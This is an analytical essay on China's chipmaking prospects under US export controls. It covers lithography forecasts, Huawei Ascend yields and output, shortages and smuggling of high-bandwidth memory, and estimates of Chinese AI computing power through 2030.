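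China has an EUV prototype that makes the light but has not made a working chip. Its builders used parts salvaged from old ASML machines, and people in the project said building it would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. In October, Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reported on a separate 15-watt light source from a Shanghai start-up that is three to five years from mass production. Production machines need hundreds of watts. Weak light sources held up ASML's machines too, and Jon Y recalled in the Stratechery interview that their power stayed "flat, flat, flat for years" before a sudden jump. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, was also unimpressed by China's announcements.

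So far, China has mainly used ASML's older DUV scanners in place of its EUV scanners. Etch and deposition let SMIC make 7nm features with imported DUV scanners, as Jon Y's argument would predict, but SMIC still needs the scanners. In his script on Liang, Jon Y called 7nm the last node that the older technology could reach. That has held up so far, if N+3 counts as a 7nm process.

Chemicals may prove even harder. According to AI Futures Project, Chinese producers have less than 1% of the market even for DUV photoresist. This supports Jon Y's pessimism about chemicals and suggests that his argument about lithography doesn't apply to everything China imports.

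### When China might have its own machines

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used ASML's history to estimate when Chinese-made machines will be in large-scale commercial use. One method takes the time the world industry needed to get from early development to mature production and adds it to the date China's effort began. The other matches China's latest prototype with an old ASML machine and adds the years ASML needed from that point.

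| Chinese-made machine | From the start of development | From a comparable ASML machine |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV capable of 7nm | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV capable of 5nm | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

For DUV, for example, the forecasters judged a 2025 Chinese prototype to be about level with ASML's 2007 machines. ASML had a 7nm-capable machine eight years later, and TSMC was using such machines for commercial 7nm production three years after that. Adding the same intervals to 2025 gives 2033 for a Chinese 7nm-capable machine and 2036 for its use in commercial production.

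These ranges come without probabilities and rest on one company's experience. China could be faster because it knows which approaches worked. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before it settled on tin, and China can skip that step. Stolen secrets, poached engineers and AI tools could also help, though the forecasters call the effect of AI a large source of uncertainty. Weak suppliers and inexperienced chipmakers could slow China down.

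Other forecasts are earlier. Dylan Patel predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully home-made DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. Forecasters on Metaculus gave an 87% chance that a Chinese fab would have a volume production process using EUV before 2033. The question's headline does not specify a Chinese-made machine or a 5nm process, which explains some of the difference, but volume production is still a demanding condition. If the Shanghai light source takes three to five years to reach mass production, it will get there between 2029 and 2031, leaving very little time before 2033 to build a reliable scanner around it and bring a factory up to volume. The Metaculus figure looks too high unless another Chinese project is much further along or China gets hold of foreign machines.

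### What would count as success

None of these dates matters by Jon Y's standard, under which controls succeed only if China stops.

Dylan Patel agrees that China fills the gaps left by US export controls, but he blames Washington for imposing the controls piecemeal. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he compared chipmaking to a jigsaw puzzle. If the US removes one piece, China can concentrate on making that piece, and by the time the US removes two more, China has a domestic industry to build on. He thought Washington should either remove every piece at once or let China do as it liked.

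He also thought the rules were backwards, because China could import tools good enough to make better AI chips than those Western companies were allowed to sell it. At the time, China accounted for about 48% of ASML's revenue. That share had fallen to about 16% by the first half of 2026, although Chinese factories were still buying many DUV machines.

Patel's tougher option is still open. The MATCH Act, a proposal in Congress, is meant to cut off the immersion DUV machine that China can still import. If it passed and the governments of ASML's other customers went along, SMIC would have to expand with Aishengna's machines or whatever it had stockpiled. That would test Jon Y's claim far more severely than the loss of EUV did, because China could still fall back on DUV when it lost EUV.

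Defenders of the controls care about how much computing power China has and when. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats computing power as a defining constraint on AI, and EUV machines as part of America's leverage over computing power. A delay is enough if it lasts as long as the lead matters. There is good evidence of delay. TechInsights' *China's Chipmakers* (2025) said that controls had stalled SMIC's progress past 7nm, and the processor that appeared at the end of that year was only slightly more advanced than that. TSMC, by comparison, started 7nm production in 2018 and now makes 2nm chips.

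The controls delay China, but they also build up the Chinese toolmakers that may one day make them useless. Whether the delay is worth this depends on how soon the computing power will matter. A stronger Chinese tool industry in the late 2030s is acceptable to someone who expects the next five or ten years of AI to be decisive, but not to someone who wants to keep China out of advanced chips for good.

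Jon Y's own history of SMIC supports those who defend the controls. TSMC's lawsuits did not stop SMIC, which went on to make 7nm chips, so they failed by the standard he gave Dwarkesh Patel. But he titled his video *When TSMC Sued SMIC and Won*, and by his account SMIC lost about ten years.

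## Huawei's Ascend chips and how much AI computing power China can make

Huawei's Ascend has a larger share of China's AI chip market than any other Chinese design. "Everything they touch, they seem to succeed in," Jon Y told Dylan Patel in 2024. He thought Huawei had adopted its culture of "struggle" from the Communist Party, and said its staff work as if the country depended on every task. This is hearsay, and Huawei still can't buy some parts, however hard its staff work.

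Jon Y asked whether Huawei's dominance hurts other Chinese firms but did not give his own answer. In *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, a 2025 ChinaTalk conversation, Doug O'Laughlin accused Huawei of stealing tool designs from other Chinese firms, including the etching company AMEC. Huawei has not crowded out every rival, though. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) expected Huawei to share the lead with Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer. Both firms need the same scarce memory, so one firm's growth may soon limit the other's.

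### One big data centre

In the 2024 conversation, Patel argued that China could match any single American AI lab by 2025 or 2026, using foreign chips alone, if Xi Jinping sent every chip to one place. He said that more than a million Nvidia chips a year were still reaching China, and that it was making fewer than a million of its own. American labs were training models on clusters of about 100,000 chips, and no Chinese company had a cluster that size.

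Jon Y feared that a bureaucrat in charge would be a single point of failure, and he also feared sabotage. A giant project attracts attention, and he imagined a "little worm" knocking out chips in the middle of a training run. Patel doubted that sabotage would be so simple, but he accepted that pooling has a drawback, because fewer teams would try out their own ideas.

In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) described China's chips as scattered among dozens of developers. Patel's tone had changed by early 2026, when he said in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that Chinese labs were not adding computing power nearly as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic. He expected each of those two companies to have ten gigawatts by the end of 2027.

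### From wafer to working chip

Patel estimated in 2024 that SMIC could process 25,000 to 35,000 7nm wafers a month and get 50 to 80 good Ascend chips from each. That would be 15 to 34 million chips a year if all of those wafers were used for Ascends, but Patel assumed that most would be used for phone chips.

His figure for good chips per wafer is too high. The logic die in the Ascend 910 series measures about 665 mm². The usual approximation for the number of dies that fit on a wafer is:

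N = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies at the wafer's round edge. For a 300mm wafer and a 665 mm² die, N is about 80. Eighty good chips per wafer would therefore mean a perfect yield, but Patel called the yield bad.

A more cautious calculation uses the yield formula from the discussion of SMIC's processes, with 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre. The Ascend 910C joins two 665 mm² dies in one package. Its successor, the Ascend 950, uses two smaller dies of about 400 mm² each, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends.

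| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies that fit on a wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 26% | 45% |
| Working dies per wafer | 21.2 | 64.3 |
| Two-die chips a year from 10,000 wafers a month | 1.3 million | 3.9 million |

The yields are illustrative, but they show why Huawei would accept a weaker chip. On paper, a 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and a 950 has about half. But the 950s made from the same number of wafers would provide about twice as much total computing power as the 910Cs. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also presents smaller dies and advanced packaging as a way for Chinese firms to reach reasonable yields and large volumes.

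The gain depends on the new process having no more defects than the old one. Epoch AI believes the 950's dies come from N+3, SMIC's newest process, which TechInsights judged in March 2026 to be unfit for data-centre chips. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, only about 19 of the 143 dies would work. Output would then fall below 1.2 million chips a year, and Huawei would have been better off making the old chip on the old process.

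A packaging firm then mounts the working dies beside the memory on an interposer, a slab of silicon carrying thousands of fine wires. Chinese companies have decades of experience in packaging, but a failure at this stage wastes both working dies and good memory. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Ascend packages succeed, which would cut the totals in the table to about 1.0 and 3.1 million.

### The dies that TSMC made

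Huawei's actual output has been far smaller than SMIC's capacity would allow. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that Huawei made 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs.

Much of the silicon in Huawei's Ascend chips was made outside China. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of the export controls. It used a shell company, Sophgo, to buy about $500 million of wafers. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix.

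The older 910B uses one die and the 910C uses two, so the chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 contained roughly two million dies. TSMC's 2.9 million dies would have been enough for all of those chips, even after some losses in packaging. SMIC did make Ascend dies in those years, but the shipments are poor evidence that it could have supplied Huawei without TSMC. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, goes further and raises the possibility that SMIC made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs.

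Patel and colleagues were more optimistic about SMIC. They expected the TSMC dies to run out by the middle of 2026 and thought SMIC would have enough capacity by then to replace them. They estimated its capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. At the yield in the table, 6,000 wafers a month would have been enough for every Ascend shipped that year.

### Memory

In 2023, the hosts of Hear This Idea asked Jon Y what else might hold AI hardware back. He said he didn't see many other bottlenecks. "I think memory is the main issue," he told them. The hosts recalled from one of his videos that fetching data from outside a chip takes about 200 times as much energy as doing the arithmetic on it. In his ideal design, memory would fill half a wafer and hold the entire model next to the logic, though he thought this might cost too much.

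He was talking about the engineering, not China's supply. But memory has become China's worst shortage because HBM is so hard to replace. Patel explained in 2026 that one stack of the latest HBM takes up about 13 millimetres of a chip's edge and delivers around 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary DDR5 memory in the same space delivers at most about a twentieth of that.

China had stocked up on HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Patel and colleagues counted 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Seven million arrived in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

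In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that this foreign HBM would run out by the end of the year. They expected CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, to produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could have made more than five million with unlimited HBM.

Huawei responded by selling the 950 in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR's memory, probably a relative of the low-power memory found in phones, moves 1.6 terabytes a second. Huawei aims this version at prefill, when a model processes the user's prompt, because prefill needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched. The 950DT has HBM and moves 4 terabytes a second. It suits the next stage, decoding, when the model generates its answer one piece at a time and the chip has to reread the model's stored numbers for each one.

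CXMT has been slow to supply HBM. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had planned to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but had not yet placed orders for mass production. HBM3 is a generation behind the HBM3E in Nvidia's H200. On November 25, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that still no Chinese maker had HBM in volume. Huawei was nevertheless shipping HBM, without naming its source.

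Some of the HBM supply comes from smugglers. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays a report by The Information that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM, and has told some that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory. The smugglers exploit a gap in the American rule, which bans HBM sold by itself but restricts packaged chips based on their processors. They have HBM attached to weak processors that nobody wants, ship the packages to Hong Kong, carry them over the border in luggage and melt the memory off. Many stacks crack or warp. The report relies on anonymous sources and gives no volumes, but SemiAnalysis had described the same method in 2025.

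A Shenzhen broker said that an HBM3E unit that cost several hundred dollars a year earlier now cost about $4,000. The price of Huawei's 950DT also rose 20 to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) in September, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, which gave the chip the same memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At the new price, the B300 offers almost twice as much, although a Chinese buyer can't simply order one at the $40,000 Epoch AI assumes.

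### Many weak chips in place of a few strong ones

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, whereas Nvidia's NVL72 puts 72 chips in one rack. On ChinaTalk, Patel said the Huawei system has two to three times the computing power and memory of Nvidia's but draws about 550 kilowatts, compared with 140. It therefore needs 1.3 to 2 times as much electricity for the same work. Patel considered that acceptable for China, which builds power plants far more readily than the United States.

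The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is meant to connect 8,192 chips. In the CloudMatrix, all the chips can send data at full speed at once. Huawei can't maintain that across thousands of chips, so the SuperPoD has layers of switches, and data travelling between distant chips may have to queue. Its performance depends on how much of the traffic the software can keep between neighbouring chips. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge this.

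Software is another weakness. Developers describe CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA programming tools, as unstable and badly documented. The Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's researchers also measured the 910C at 60% of an H100's performance, compared with three-quarters on paper. Estimates based on paper specifications, including those below, therefore probably overstate the performance of Huawei's chips.

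### How much Huawei made in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, based on how many chips each source of memory could support. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to produce the same number.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
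| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The total is five times the SemiAnalysis forecast, but the two figures for how many chips Chinese HBM can support are fairly close. The rest of Huawei's total came mainly from a chip that uses slower memory instead of HBM, and also from leftover stock and smuggling. SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei found a narrower use for the chip.

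Epoch AI admits that the smuggling figures are highly speculative. Downing reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November. If so, the figure of 240,000 units with Chinese HBM also looks doubtful.

The 1.5 million Ascends have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2026 production to equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or about 3.3% without the 240,000 doubtful chips. If China pooled all the Ascends, it would still have a formidable amount of computing power by 2025 standards, about three times that of xAI's Colossus, which McGuire called the largest data centre then operating.

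### Forecasts to 2030

McGuire's forecast assumes how many chips Huawei will make. In his middle case, Huawei makes 400,000 in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027, and its computing power as a percentage of Nvidia's falls from under 3% to 1%. His aggressive case doubles the production figures, and the percentage falls from 5% to 4% to 2%. He described 800,000 chips in 2025 as twice the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published almost exactly that number three months earlier, so his aggressive case is the realistic one for 2025. Huawei still falls further behind in that case because he expects Nvidia to make more and better chips each year.

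Epoch AI instead models the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, and it assumes that Huawei gets 75% of that HBM at first and 65% later. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

The reason for the gap changes over those years. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which makes the total gap almost 200 times. By 2028, the memory gap shrinks to 11 times, but Nvidia gets nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the total gap is still about 100 times. More memory alone won't close it, because SMIC's processes limit how much computing power each chip can get from that memory.

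Epoch AI also tried some extreme cases. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied to it in 2028, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI estimated that this much memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. At the Shenzhen broker's price, it would cost about $300 billion, even if each unit held 36 gigabytes. In another case, Chinese factories would process two million DRAM wafers a month in 2030, and Huawei would reach 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. The two million figure is generous, since Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026* cites a projection of 1.41 million.

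Huawei's roadmap calls for each new Ascend chip to double the performance of the last, up to the 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from bigger packages with more silicon, which Nvidia can also make. Epoch AI expects the 970 to be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, four years after the B200 appeared.

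After that, Huawei is counting on LogicFolding, its method of stacking layers of logic. It plans to use the method in phone chips first and in an Ascend chip only in 2030, and it hopes to match the density of a 1.4nm process by 2031. Phone chips come first because smaller dies have higher yields. If 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, a stack of two has a 49% chance of working. At the same defect density, the yield formula gives 12% for 800 mm² dies and less than 2% for stacks of two. Manufacturers can reduce the loss by testing dies before bonding them, but they still pay for the bad dies. Nvidia is expected to stack logic in 2028, on a much denser process.

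Patel was less certain about the longer run, and in the 2026 interview he wouldn't put numbers on 2035 because the uncertainty was too large. He said the United States would pull further ahead if AI revenue kept compounding and paid for ever more data centres. If those investments brought only mediocre returns, he thought China would have time to build its own complete supply chain and could eventually outproduce the West.

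### Nvidia chips, bought and rented

Huawei's output is only part of the computing power available to Chinese companies. President Trump has agreed to let Nvidia's H200 chip into China. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give the country more computing power in 2026 than it could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. That is more than three times Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei. The licence terms allow large sales. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the exporter must show that the chips' total processing performance is no more than half of what it ships to customers in the United States.

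Chinese companies can also rent chips. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could use Nvidia's newest chips through Oracle and Google, and that Malaysia had become a huge market for data centres that rent out such chips. They saw one advantage for Washington, which could cut off access to rented chips later.

It began to do so on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a new rule requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule aims to stop Chinese users from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,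 Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It also gives foundries fewer ways to clear an advanced chip from an unapproved designer, which should make it harder for another company to order dies for Huawei, as Sophgo did.

How much computing power China loses will depend on what officials count as significant and how many licences they grant. Labs that can no longer rent Nvidia chips will want more Ascends, but Huawei is already telling customers to supply their own memory. Epoch AI thinks that Chinese labs forced to use Ascends would expose faults in Huawei's CANN software and help fix them, as Nvidia's big customers have done for CUDA.
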